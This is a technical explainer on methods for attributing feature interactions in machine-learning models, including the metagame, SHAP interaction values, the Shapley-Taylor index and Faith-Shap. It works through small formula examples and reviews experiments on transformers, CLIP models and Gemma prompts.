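The Shapley value gives a masked feature a score of zero because adding that feature does not change the model's output. Integrated gradients do the same because they multiply the average slope by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is zero. If only feature i is present, all other scores are therefore zero, and completeness requires i's score to be f({i}) − f(∅), the pure individual effect m_i. This holds for any number of features and any form of interaction, so the diagonal of these two methods contains no interaction effects.

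It also holds for any baseline. With the baseline (1, 1), the running example has pure individual effects of 2 and 8, which are the diagonal entries of both the Meta-Shapley value and Meta-IG.

Gradient × input is not complete, so its diagonal can be wrong. For the function x1², the gradient is 2·x1 and the score is 2·x1². At x1 = 2, the score is 8, but the model's output is 4. The function has no other feature, so the error cannot be leakage. The inner method overestimates the effect of x1, and the metagame leaves that estimate unchanged. Meta-G×I gets the individual effect right in the running example because that effect is linear in x1.

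Gradient × input misstates even a linear effect if the baseline is not zero. With the baseline (1, 1), it gives x1 a score of 2·(1 + 1) = 4 at the masked input (2, 1), but moving x1 from 1 to 2 raises the output by only 2. The method multiplies the slope by the feature's value, 2, instead of its change from the baseline, 1. However, the diagonal is correct for ReLU networks without bias terms if the baseline is zero, because gradient × input is complete for them.

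Baniecki and colleagues call φ_i({i}) the "pure individual effect" for every inner method. The name fits complete methods such as integrated gradients. For others, including the attention-based methods that they apply to language, vision and image-generation models, φ_i({i}) is only the score that the method gives to a feature on its own. Whether that score measures a change in the model's output depends on the inner method.

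### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

The idea of explaining one feature's score by altering another is older than the metagame. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) used it in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* to study models that predict, for example, where proteins bind to DNA. These proteins recognize short sequence patterns called motifs, and several proteins often work together. The researchers wanted to know which motifs or single DNA letters influenced one another in the model.

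Deep Feature Interaction Maps calculates the scores of all features in the original sequence, alters one feature (the source) while leaving the others unchanged, and calculates the scores again. The source's influence on another feature (the target) is the change in the target's score. The scores come from gradient × input and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference sequence.

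The method was tested on 60,000 simulated sequences of 200 letters, containing planted motifs of the proteins ELF1 and SIX5. A sequence counted as positive only if it contained both motifs. Motifs of two other proteins appeared at random and did not affect the label. A small network learned the task perfectly, and only pairs of an ELF1 and a SIX5 motif received high interaction scores. The correct answer was a pair of motifs, not a number, so the experiment tested only whether the method could detect the interaction.

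If altering a feature means setting it to the baseline, the maps give the same off-diagonal entries as the metagame for the running example (18 and 36 with gradient × input). The two methods differ when more features interact, because the maps measure only what happens when the source is the last feature added. Suppose the output of x1·x2·x3 is 18, so each feature has a Shapley score of 6. Removing either x2 or x3 lowers the score of x1 by 6, so the two influences sum to 12, twice the score they are supposed to explain. The metagame averages over the orders in which features can be added and gives x2 and x3 an influence of 3 each.

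The maps also have no diagonal, so they do not show individual effects. Janizek and colleagues noted that the method suits inputs with only a few possible values, such as the four letters of DNA, because it tries every alternative value of the source. The metagame avoids this limitation by using a single baseline value, but its results then depend on which baseline is chosen.

Greenside and colleagues warned that any weakness of the attribution method carries over to the interaction scores, and that the scores are meaningful only where the model predicts correctly. They recommended comparing several attribution methods. The same advice applies to the metagame, which cannot correct its inner method.

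### Sum of Powers and the Shapley-Taylor index

Sum of Powers comes even closer to the metagame. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn introduced it in 2023 as a gradient-based counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index, which already kept interactions out of the scores of single features. For a pair of features i and j, Sum of Powers works as follows:

1. Hold x_i at its real value and treat i's integrated-gradients score as a function of the other features.
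2. Calculate the Shapley value of j for that function.
3. Repeat both steps with i and j exchanged, and add the two results.

A single feature's score is its pure individual effect, f({i}) − f(∅). In the running example, this is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The two results for the pair are 6 and 12, so the pair's score is 18.

The first two steps are the metagame with integrated gradients as the inner method. But Sum of Powers gives only the total for each pair and was defined only for integrated gradients. Baniecki and colleagues keep the two directions separate and allow any inner method.

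They state the connection as a theorem. Adding the two directions of Meta-IG gives the Sum of Powers score of the pair, and adding those of the Meta-Shapley value gives its Shapley-Taylor score:

φ_{j→i} + φ_{i→j} = score of the pair {i, j}

For both Meta-IG and the Meta-Shapley value, the diagonal entries equal the scores of the single features. For Meta-IG, this follows directly from the definitions. In the simplest case for the Meta-Shapley value, only two features interact. Each feature's Shapley score includes half of the interaction, that half disappears when the other feature is absent, and the two off-diagonal entries add up to the full interaction.

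The two directions of the Meta-Shapley value are always equal, so each is exactly half of the Shapley-Taylor score. Anyone who has already computed that score can fill in the table by dividing it by two, without running the metagame. The metagame adds more for gradient-based and attention-based methods, most of which had no interaction scores that kept individual effects separate.

### What the direction of an influence means

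In the Meta-IG table, x1 has an influence of 12 on the score of x2, while x2 has an influence of 6 on the score of x1. The difference arises because integrated gradients give x2 two thirds of the interaction, not because x1 is dominant. All of x2's share depends on the presence of x1, so it counts in the metagame as the influence of x1 on x2. The feature to which the output responds more strongly therefore has the larger score and appears to be more influenced by the other.

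When features interact only in pairs, φ_{j→i} is i's share of the interaction between i and j. Its direction shows which feature's score contains that share, and the inner method alone determines the size of the share. Replacing x2² with 3·x2 in the running example leaves all four masked outputs unchanged but changes the Meta-IG entries from 6 and 12 to 9 and 9.

This dependence remains because the metagame changes only the outer step. To calculate the score of x1 at (2, 3), integrated gradients, the inner method, still move both features together from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Keeping x1 present shows how much of that score is interaction, but does not change how integrated gradients divide the interaction between x1 and x2.

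The function x1·x2 − x1·x2⁹ is an extreme case. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, every pure effect is zero. Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0.4 and x2 a score of −0.4, and Meta-IG gives zero on the diagonal, φ_{2→1} = 0.4 and φ_{1→2} = −0.4. The two directions correctly sum to zero, since the pair has no net interaction at this input, but taken separately they suggest two influences of opposite sign.

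A user who wants to rank interactions by size should therefore add the two directions. In the function x1·x2 + x3·x4⁹, with all features equal to 1, both pairs have an interaction of 1. Meta-IG gives 0.5 for each direction of the first pair, but 0.1 and 0.9 for the two directions of the second. A ranking of single entries would put one direction of the second pair at the top and the other at the bottom, even though both pairs have the same total.

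None of these influences is causal in the ordinary sense. Suppose that in a model of loan defaults, income has a negative influence on the score of debts. Debts then add less to the predicted risk when the model receives the applicant's real income than when it receives the baseline income. This does not mean that a higher income would reduce the applicant's debts. The metagame changes the model's inputs one by one and uses no information about how they affect each other in the world.

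Direction can still be useful when the question has a direction. Greenside and colleagues studied genetic variants that change a single letter of DNA and asked which nearby motifs each variant affected. In one case, replacing an A with a G removed the importance of the entire JUND protein motif around it. Experiments had found weaker binding with the G. The question here is how the variant affects the motif, so the two directions don't need to be added.

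Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) use direction in a different sense. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, they argue that symmetric scores miss some of the ways words influence each other in language models, and they draw the interactions as a directed graph. Baniecki and colleagues calculate that Lu, Ma and Zhang's index gives 9 in each direction for the running example. The index has no score for individual effects, so it cannot break down a feature's attribution.

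Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) also draw a directed graph in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, and use it to find influential features and groups of interchangeable ones. Their bivariate Shapley value counts the model's output only when the target is present, and divides that output instead of the target's score, so both rows sum to 20 in the running example.

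The bivariate Shapley value can therefore be nonzero even when a model has no interactions. For f(x) = x1 with x1 = 2, it gives x1 an influence of 1 on x2, although the function does not use x2. The Meta-Shapley value is zero, because the score of x2 is zero whether or not x1 is present. A high directed score can reflect a strong individual effect in the bivariate Shapley graph but reflects only an interaction in the Meta-Shapley graph, so the two kinds of graph are not interchangeable.

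### The cost of a full table

The exact calculation needs the features' scores on every masked input. One run of an attribution method usually returns the scores of all features at once, so going through the masked inputs once is enough to fill every row of the table. But the number of masked inputs doubles with each additional feature. With 10 features, there are 1,023 masked inputs that have at least one feature present. If integrated gradients need 50 gradient evaluations for each input, the total is about 51,000 evaluations. With 20 features, it is more than 52 million.

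The Meta-Shapley value is cheaper because, like the serial Shapley value, it only recombines the 2^d outputs that an exact Shapley value needs anyway.

Baniecki and colleagues calculate the table exactly for fewer than 20 features and recommend sampling for 20 or more. Random sampling of masked inputs works well for a moderate number of features when the user wants many rows, because each sample can serve several targets. With many features and only a few targets, they prefer methods that fit a regression to the sampled scores, which requires a separate fit for each target. For a language model prompt of d tokens, they used 32·(d − 1) masked inputs, or 1,600 for 51 tokens. Sampling makes the off-diagonal entries approximate, but the diagonal remains exact because it needs only one masked input per feature.

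Many questions do not require the full table, because d + 1 model runs are enough to find the pure individual effects. If the inner method is complete, subtracting a feature's pure effect from its ordinary score gives the part of that score due to interactions. In the running example, this is 11 − 2 = 9 for the Shapley score of x1 and 9 − 0 = 9 for that of x2. Three model runs and the ordinary scores are therefore enough here to tell whether a feature acts alone, without the metagame.

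Finding out which partners are responsible for the rest of the score generally requires the metagame, but a faster calculation is exact if features interact only in pairs. In that case, the change in i's score when j alone is removed from the full input equals φ_{j→i}. As in Deep Feature Interaction Maps, this takes one attribution run on the full input and one for each removed feature, so 20 features need 21 runs instead of about a million. The row sums provide a partial check on the assumption. If a feature's individual score and the changes from removing each of the others do not add up to its ordinary score, larger groups of features must be interacting.

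## What happens to interactions among three or more features

A d × d table has entries for single features and pairs but none for larger groups. If three features interact, a method must either spread that interaction over the existing entries or leave it out, and then the table no longer sums to f(x) − f(b). The function

f(x) = x1·x2·x3

shows the options. At the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1, and it drops to 0 if any feature is missing. The Möbius transform therefore assigns 1 to the triple and 0 to every smaller group. The Shapley value of each feature is 1/3.

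The three features play identical roles, so a method that treats them equally fills the table with only two numbers: a for each of the three diagonal entries and b for each of the six off-diagonal ones. If the rows sum to the Shapley values, then

a + 2b = 1/3.

A method can choose only one of the two numbers freely. If it gives the pairs too much, the diagonal has to be negative.

The serial Shapley value sets both a and b to 1/9. The Meta-Shapley value keeps the target feature present, so a is 0 and b is 1/6. When x1 is the target, its score rises from 0 to 1/3 only once both x2 and x3 have been added. Each of them is added second in half of the orders, so each gets half of 1/3, or 1/6.

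Three older indices score pairs without a direction. Baniecki and colleagues fit them into the table by giving each direction half of the pair's score. They prove that, for all three indices, the rows then sum to the Shapley values.

### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced SHAP interaction values, which build on the Shapley interaction index. The index starts from the extra effect that features i and j have together when the features in a set S are already present:

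∇_ij(S) = f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

If S is empty, this is the pure interaction of the pair. The index averages the extra effect over random orders in which i and j arrive together, as if they were one player. SHAP interaction values give half of this average to each direction, and the main effect is whatever remains of the feature's Shapley value:

φ_{i→i} = φ_i − Σ_{j≠i} φ_{j→i}

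In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 together have an extra effect of 1 if x3 is already present and 0 otherwise. Treated as a single player, the pair can arrive before or after x3, so the average extra effect is 1/2, split equally into 1/4 for each direction. The main effect of x1 is its Shapley value minus its shares of the interactions with x2 and x3, which is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6.

This value is negative even though no feature ever lowers the output. The three pairs together receive 1.5 times the interaction, as in the example by Dhamdhere and colleagues, so the main effects must cancel the excess.

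The same thing happens with larger groups. A pair in a group T receives the group's interaction if it arrives after the other members, which has probability 1/(|T| − 1). Half of this goes to each direction, and each row contains |T| − 1 such entries, so they always add up to half of the interaction. The feature's Shapley value contains only 1/|T| of it. The main effect is therefore

φ_{i→i} = m_i + Σ_T (1/|T| − 1/2)·m_T, over all groups T of two or more features that contain i.

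Pairwise interactions have zero weight in SHAP main effects, unlike in the diagonal of the serial Shapley value. Interactions among three, four and ten features have weights of −1/6, −1/4 and −2/5. If ten features produce an output of 1 only when all are present, their main effects sum to −4 and their pair scores to 5.

Positive interactions thus make SHAP main effects too small and the serial diagonal too large. A user can check for this by running the model with each feature alone. If a feature's main effect differs from its pure individual effect under the same masking method, the feature takes part in an interaction among three or more features.

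### Adding larger groups one size at a time

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends SHAP interaction values to groups of up to n features. The resulting n-Shapley values are the ordinary Shapley values for n = 1, SHAP interaction values for n = 2 and the Möbius transform for n = d.

Each step from n − 1 to n scores the groups of n features with the Shapley interaction index, then corrects the scores of smaller groups using fixed coefficients called Bernoulli numbers. The first two used are −1/2 and 1/6. In the three-feature example, the index gives the triple a score of 1, so at n = 3 each pair's score becomes 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and each feature's score becomes −1/6 + 1/6 = 0.

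| n | Each feature | Each pair | Triple | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The individual score moves from 1/3 to −1/6 before it reaches the correct value of 0. A more detailed explanation can therefore give single features the wrong sign even when a simpler one does not.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values recover a model's components when n is at least the number of features in its largest interaction. The same holds for the Shapley-Taylor and faithful Shapley indices, so all three give the correct pairwise table for a model with no interactions beyond pairs.

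A classifier that predicts income from ten features illustrates the effect of n, the largest number of features whose interaction gets its own score. When the Shapley values for age were plotted against age, the points were scattered, because the score for a given age also depended on the person's other features. The scatter shrank at n = 2 and n = 4. At n = 10, where every interaction has its own score, the score for age depended on age alone.

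### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues also average the extra effect ∇_ij(S) over random orders, but the two features arrive separately, and S contains the features that arrive before both of them. In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 receive the interaction only if x3 comes first. This happens in a third of the orders, so the pair scores 1/3, or 1/6 in each direction.

In any order, the whole interaction goes to exactly one pair, the last two features added. The pair scores therefore sum to 1, so there is no excess to remove from the single features, and their scores are their pure individual effects.

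For larger groups, the index divides the interaction equally among all pairs in the group:

score of {i, j} = Σ_T 2·m_T / (|T|·(|T| − 1)), over all groups T that contain both i and j

### The faithful Shapley index

*Faith-Shap* treats the scores as a small model that should predict the masked outputs. The prediction for a set S is the baseline output plus the scores of all single features and pairs inside S. The index chooses the scores with the smallest weighted squared error over all sets, and the predictions must be exact when no feature or every feature is present. With d features, a set of s features has a weight proportional to

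(d − 1) / [C(d, s)·s·(d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The paper proves that only this weighting makes the index complete, linear and symmetric, with a score of zero for features the model ignores. If the small model contains only single features, the same procedure returns the Shapley values.

In the three-feature example, let u be the score of each feature and w the score of each pair. An exact prediction for the full input requires 3u + 3w = 1, so w = 1/3 − u. The small model then predicts u when one feature is present and 2u + w = u + 1/3 when two are. Both true outputs are 0, and all six of these sets have the same weight. Minimizing u² + (u + 1/3)² gives u = −1/6 and w = 1/2, the same scores as SHAP interaction values. The predictions compare with those of the Shapley-Taylor index as follows:

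| Features present | True output | Shapley-Taylor | Faithful Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors over the six partly masked inputs sum to 1/3 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 1/6 for the faithful index. The faithful index fits better by making an error for single features, where the Shapley-Taylor index makes none.

Dhamdhere and colleagues require interaction distribution, a condition that keeps larger interactions out of single-feature scores. *Faith-Shap* calls this condition less intuitive than its own requirement of a good fit. A good fit is the better criterion for predicting how the model responds to arbitrary masks. But with that criterion, the score of −1/6 is a regression coefficient, and a user would be wrong to read it as the effect of a feature by itself.

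### The methods compared

The next table gives the entries for x1·x2·x3 and the general rule for a pure interaction of size 1 among t features:

| Method | Diagonal, t = 3 | Ordered pair, t = 3 | Diagonal, any t ≥ 3 | Ordered pair, any t ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/t² | 1/t² |
| Meta-Shapley value | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/(t(t − 1)) |
| Shapley-Taylor index, halved | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/(t(t − 1)) |
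| SHAP interaction values | −1/6 | 1/4 | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(2(t − 1)) |
| Faithful Shapley index, halved | −1/6 | 1/4 | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 3/(t(t + 1)) |
| Möbius transform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Only the pair scores are halved. The Möbius transform gives the whole interaction to the group of t features, which has no place in the table.)

SHAP interaction values and the faithful index agree for three features but not for four, where their diagonal entries are −1/4 and −1/5, respectively. The difference grows with the size of the group. For ten features the entries are −0.40 and −0.15, and for still larger groups the SHAP entry approaches −1/2 while the faithful index's entry approaches zero.

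### Pair scores still mix pairs with larger groups

The Shapley-Taylor index and the Meta-Shapley value have a pure diagonal, but their pair scores are not pure. In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 score 1/3 as a pair although they do nothing together without x3. The function

g(x) = (x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)/3

has exactly the same scores at (1, 1, 1), and there each pair really does add 1/3. The two models behave differently if x3 is missing, since f then returns 0 and g returns 1/3. A user who saw only the table could not tell which model produced it.

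A pair score of zero can be misleading too. In

x1·x2·x3 − ⅓·x1·x2

the pair x1 and x2 has a pure interaction of −1/3, and its share of the three-feature interaction is +1/3. These cancel, so the Shapley-Taylor score is zero for two features that interact in both terms.

One remedy is to score larger groups as well. The metagame can do this by measuring the joint influence of two features on the score of a third. Baniecki and colleagues use this to study the influence of pairs of words on parts of an image. For x1·x2·x3, when x1 is present, adding x2 or x3 alone leaves the score of x1 at 0, but adding both raises it to 1/3. Their separate influences are therefore 0, and their pure joint influence is 1/3. However, d features have d·(d − 1)·(d − 2)/2 such joint influences, or 3,420 for 20 features.

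### Individual effects off the diagonal

The bivariate Shapley value of Masoomi and colleagues has the opposite fault of including individual effects in the entries for pairs. Its off-diagonal entry φ_{j→i} is the part of j's Shapley value that comes from orders in which i comes before j. This part includes j's full contribution in those orders, whether or not it depends on i.

In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x1·x2² at (2, 3), x1 adds 20 if x2 is already present. This happens in half of the orders, so φ_{1→2} is 10. This entry contains half of x1's individual effect of 2 and half of the interaction of 18. The other halves are on x2's diagonal.

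| | Influence of x1 | Influence of x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target x1 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Target x2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The errors grow with the number of features. For the sum x1 + x2 + … + x10, with all features equal to 1 and a zero baseline, a correct table has 1 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. The bivariate Shapley value gives 5.5 in each diagonal entry and 0.5 elsewhere, although no features interact.

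Masoomi and colleagues designed the score for a different purpose, to measure how much influence a feature keeps when another is present. They illustrate it with the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". In the ordinary Shapley values, "surprisingly" strongly favours a positive verdict. The bivariate score shows that the word has no influence when "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. Masoomi and colleagues treat "worst" and "awful" as interchangeable because each removes the other's influence. These findings about redundancy are useful even if the scores do not separate individual effects from interactions.

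The asymmetric Shapley interaction of Lu and colleagues uses the same orders and removes the individual effects by subtracting what j would add without i from what j adds with i present. For x1 in the running example, the difference is 20 − 2 = 18 in half of the orders, so its score is 9. In the sum of ten features, every score is correctly zero.

The index has no individual term, and it also counts larger interactions more than once. For x1·x2·x3, it credits the interaction to whichever feature is added last, so each of the six directed scores is 1/3 and they sum to 2.

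For single words, the formula gives the same score in both directions, because swapping i and j changes neither the extra effect ∇_ij(S) nor the weights. Yet for the review "you might not buy the ideas", Lu and colleagues report a stronger influence from "might" to "not" than the reverse. The definition cannot produce this difference. A likely cause is their use of random sampling to estimate the scores.

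### The discrete counterpart of integrated Hessians

The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs and integrated Hessians can give different results even when both are computed exactly. For x1·x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each feature and 1 to the pair, while integrated Hessians give 1/4 to each feature and 1/2 to the pair. Sarpong and Commey describe the index as "a coalition-sampling approximation" of integrated Hessians, but taking more samples cannot close this gap.

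The serial Shapley value matches integrated Hessians more closely. For any product of t different features without exponents, both put 1/t² of the interaction in every entry. The Shapley-Taylor index similarly matches Sum of Powers, since both divide the interaction in such a product equally among the pairs.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn group the methods this way when they introduce their gradient-based versions. Exponents reveal the remaining differences, as in x1·x2·x3⁴ at (1, 1, 1):

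| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 | x1 and x3 | x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Only the first two methods add part of the interaction to the scores of single features. Within each pair, the gradient-based method gives more to x3 because of its exponent. Using the Shapley-Taylor index in place of integrated Hessians on a model without gradients would therefore produce a different diagonal, and in this case a more accurate one.

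### Computing the scores

A model with 20 features has about a million pure effects, and one with 100 features has about 10³⁰. Computing the pure effect of one small group still requires few masked outputs, because it depends only on those for subsets of that group. A group of three features requires eight. In a model with 100 features, 166,751 masked outputs are enough to compute the pure effects of all groups of up to three features.

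If no group of three or more features interacts, these pure effects sum to f(x). If the sum differs from f(x), at least one such group must interact. The sum can still equal f(x) when larger groups interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

The pairwise indices are harder to compute than the pure effects of pairs because they average each pair's extra effect over every possible set of other features. Tree models allow a shortcut, since a tree of depth D tests at most D features on the way to any leaf. This means that no interaction in such a tree, or in a sum of such trees, can involve more than D features.

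Lundberg and colleagues use the tree structure to compute Shapley values exactly. Their algorithm moves down each tree, tracking the proportion of all feature sets that would reach each leaf. It does this separately for each set size because the Shapley weights depend on size. For T trees with at most L leaves each, maximum depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². They report a running time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

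To compute the interactions, the algorithm runs twice for each feature j, once with j fixed as present and once with j fixed as absent. The SHAP interaction value of j and another feature i is half the difference between i's scores in the two runs. A full table for 100 features takes about 200 runs, or roughly 16 seconds at the reported speed. The resulting SHAP main effects are exact, so they still contain the interactions among three or more features.

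Shortcuts of this kind also exist for some neural networks. Baniecki and colleagues apply the metagame to ConceptAttention, a method that locates concepts such as "dog" in images from an image-generating model. The usual way of masking concepts would take up to 2^d runs of the model for d concepts. They instead run it once with all concepts, store the scores from before the final normalization, and leave out the masked concepts only in that last step. With up to 24 concepts, the calculation takes seconds on one graphics processor. However, the results describe only the effect of masking in the final step, not in the whole network.

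For other models, the usual approach is to sample. One can estimate a Shapley-Taylor score by averaging the pair's extra effect over random feature orders. In the three-feature example, each order gives a pair either 0 or 1. After 100 orders, the estimate of 1/3 has a standard error of about 0.05, and halving this error takes four times as many orders.

The faithful index is the solution of a regression, so it can be estimated differently. The regression uses the same weights as KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values by regression, so one can sample masked inputs and fit a score for every feature and every pair. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, so determining all the scores requires at least about 5,000 different masked outputs.

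Sparse methods avoid fitting every possible group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Baniecki and colleagues point to two such methods from 2025, SPEX (Kang and colleagues) and ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues), which use Fourier expansions to find interactions among the words in a language model's input. A Fourier expansion also writes the masked outputs as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, but these terms are not pure effects. For x1·x2·x3, all eight groups, including the empty one, have Fourier coefficients of size 1/8, with differing signs. Reading individual effects therefore requires converting the coefficients into pure effects, which takes little work if only a few coefficients are nonzero.

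## What experiments on trained models show

The examples so far were formulas, so the correct individual effects could be worked out exactly. A trained network has no such formula, and its leakage might be too small to matter. The only direct illustration comes from Baniecki and colleagues, who observed leakage in a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### A transformer that does arithmetic

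The network has 760 parameters, a single layer and a single attention head. It takes three tokens as input: a number from −9 to 9, a plus or minus sign, and a second number from the same range. It learned to return the result almost perfectly, even for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. It was also trained on inputs in which a mask token can replace any of the three tokens, unlike an image classifier that is given blacked-out pictures only after training. If all three tokens are masked, the network returns 0. Otherwise, it returns the average result over the tokens that could stand in the masked positions.

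The correct individual effects follow from this averaging. Take 3 − (−5) = 8, and suppose that all numbers and both signs are equally common:

- The 3 alone gives 3, because the unknown second part averages zero.
- The minus sign alone gives 0, because the number after it is as likely to be negative as positive.
- The −5 alone gives 0, because the unknown sign adds it as often as it subtracts it.
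- The minus sign and the −5 together give 5.

The pure individual effects are 3, 0 and 0, and the minus sign and the −5 have an interaction of 5.

Baniecki and colleagues applied several methods to an input that contains a minus sign followed by −5. Integrated Hessians found the interaction between the two but also gave the minus sign an individual effect, which should be zero while the next number is unknown. The Meta-Shapley value correctly gave the minus sign no individual effect. It gave −5 a small individual effect and attributed most of −5's score to the interaction.

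The same example introduces Meta-AttnLRP, which uses AttnLRP as the inner method. AttnLRP, published by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, passes credit from a transformer's output back through its layers to the input tokens. It gives the minus sign a score of −4.94 and gives −5 a positive score. Meta-AttnLRP attributes −1.95 of the minus sign's score to the presence of −5. The minus sign has an influence of +5.38 on the score of −5.

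These two influences sum to 3.43, while the interaction in a perfectly averaging model is 5. The metagame does not guarantee that the two numbers match here, because AttnLRP can also assign credit to the mask token and its position.

The example shows that leakage occurs in a trained network, but not how large or common it is. Baniecki and colleagues present four inputs and no average over them. Comparing integrated Hessians with the Meta-Shapley value also changes two things, because the latter keeps the target present and uses a different inner method. A matched comparison would use Meta-IG, whose diagonal entry for the minus sign is close to zero if the network averages correctly.

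### Matching words to parts of an image

The largest experiments concern models such as CLIP, which score how well a text matches an image. Baniecki and colleagues tested them with a pointing game. They combined four photographs into a grid, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and gave the model one to four of the corresponding words. An explanation's score is the share of the total interaction that it places between each word and the patches of the correct photograph. Random explanations score 0.25. The test used ten kinds of object from the ImageNet collection, arranged in ten different grids.

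Ordinary attribution produces one map of the image for the whole text. The metagame masks different sets of words, recomputes the map each time, and calculates how much each word contributes to each patch's score. A four-word text has only 16 subsets of words, so the calculation is exact. Meta-Attention applies the metagame to maps based on the model's attention weights, and Meta-Grad-ECLIP applies it to maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method.

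| Method | CLIP, one word | CLIP, four words | MetaCLIP-2, one word | MetaCLIP-2, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Attention | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The score rose sharply, from 0.25 to 0.90, but the lower score is weak evidence of the original map's quality. If one map without negative values has to serve all four words, each part of it lies in the correct photograph for only one of them, so the score must be 0.25 however good the map is. The maximum is 0.5 with two words and 0.33 with three. The attention maps for CLIP came close to these limits, scoring 0.46 and 0.32.

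The improvement is much smaller with one word, where the ordinary map doesn't have this disadvantage. Meta-Attention gains 0.07 on CLIP and 0.01 on MetaCLIP-2, a larger model. On one version of SigLIP-2, an ordinary map scored slightly higher than its meta-version, 0.89 against 0.88.

FIxLIP and exCLIP are harder to beat because they were designed to score interactions between words and patches. FIxLIP masks words and patches and computes game-theoretic interactions, while exCLIP uses gradients. The metagame runs much faster than both, and its scores are competitive. With four words, Meta-Attention beat both methods on CLIP and tied with exCLIP on MetaCLIP-2. On the smaller of two SigLIP-2 models, FIxLIP scored 0.88 and Meta-Attention 0.82, although two other meta-versions reached 0.91. The choice of mask made little difference, as removing words, hiding them from the attention layers and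 replacing them with a filler token gave scores within 0.05 of each other.

These results do not test whether the metagame prevents leakage, because leakage cannot arise here. The target is a patch and the players are words, so the target is never among the features that change. If the outer Shapley value covers only the words, a serial calculation and the metagame are identical here.

### Locating concepts in generated images

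The next experiment applies ConceptAttention (Helbling et al., 2025) to the diffusion model FLUX.1. The method compares each image patch with every concept on a list and converts the results into shares that sum to one. The map for "dog" shows that concept's share in each patch, so adding another concept to the list changes the map.

Meta-ConceptAttention reduces this dependence by averaging a concept's share over subsets of the list. Baniecki and colleagues tested it by comparing the maps with labelled outlines of objects in two collections of photographs. These are the results for images with several concepts:

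| | ConceptAttention | Meta-ConceptAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, accuracy | 0.612 | 0.803 |
| Pascal VOC, overlap | 0.476 | 0.553 |
| MS COCO, accuracy | 0.572 | 0.706 |
| MS COCO, overlap | 0.350 | 0.390 |

Accuracy counts only pixels that belong to one of the labelled objects, so a map that labels the grass around a dog as "dog" is not penalized. The overlap score (intersection over union) does penalize such errors, and it improved by less than half as much as accuracy on both collections.

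Part of the gain may also come from a change in when the results are converted into shares. The original method converts them at each layer and then averages the shares, while the new version averages the raw results first and converts them once. The comparison does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of averaging over subsets.

More importantly, the tested version treats the target concept as one of the players instead of keeping it always present, and sets its share to zero when it is absent. Suppose "dog" has a share of 0.9 in a patch when it is the only concept besides the background, and 0.5 when "cat" is also on the list. Meta-ConceptAttention then gives (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, while the score with only the target present is 0.9. The serial Shapley value fills in its diagonal in the same way.

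Mixing individual effects with interactions is deliberate and useful for locating objects, because the user wants a map that changes little when the other items in the list change. But the higher scores are evidence for averaging over contexts, not for separating individual effects from interactions. Baniecki and colleagues also calculate how one concept influences another when the target is kept present, but they illustrate these influences without scoring them.

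### Prompts for a language model

Baniecki and colleagues also applied Meta-AttnLRP to eight versions of the language model Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens in each, such as "not" and "bad" in a travel review. For each prompt, they averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of the model's answer.

In one prompt, a user asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan. AttnLRP ranks "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and Meta-AttnLRP adds a strong interaction between "honey" and "butter". In a radiology report, "pulmonary" scores higher when "embolism" is present, while "embolism" would become more important without "pulmonary". Some negative interactions seem to reflect redundancy, as when "patient" occurs twice. Other strong pairs are just two pieces of one word, such as "summar" and "ize".

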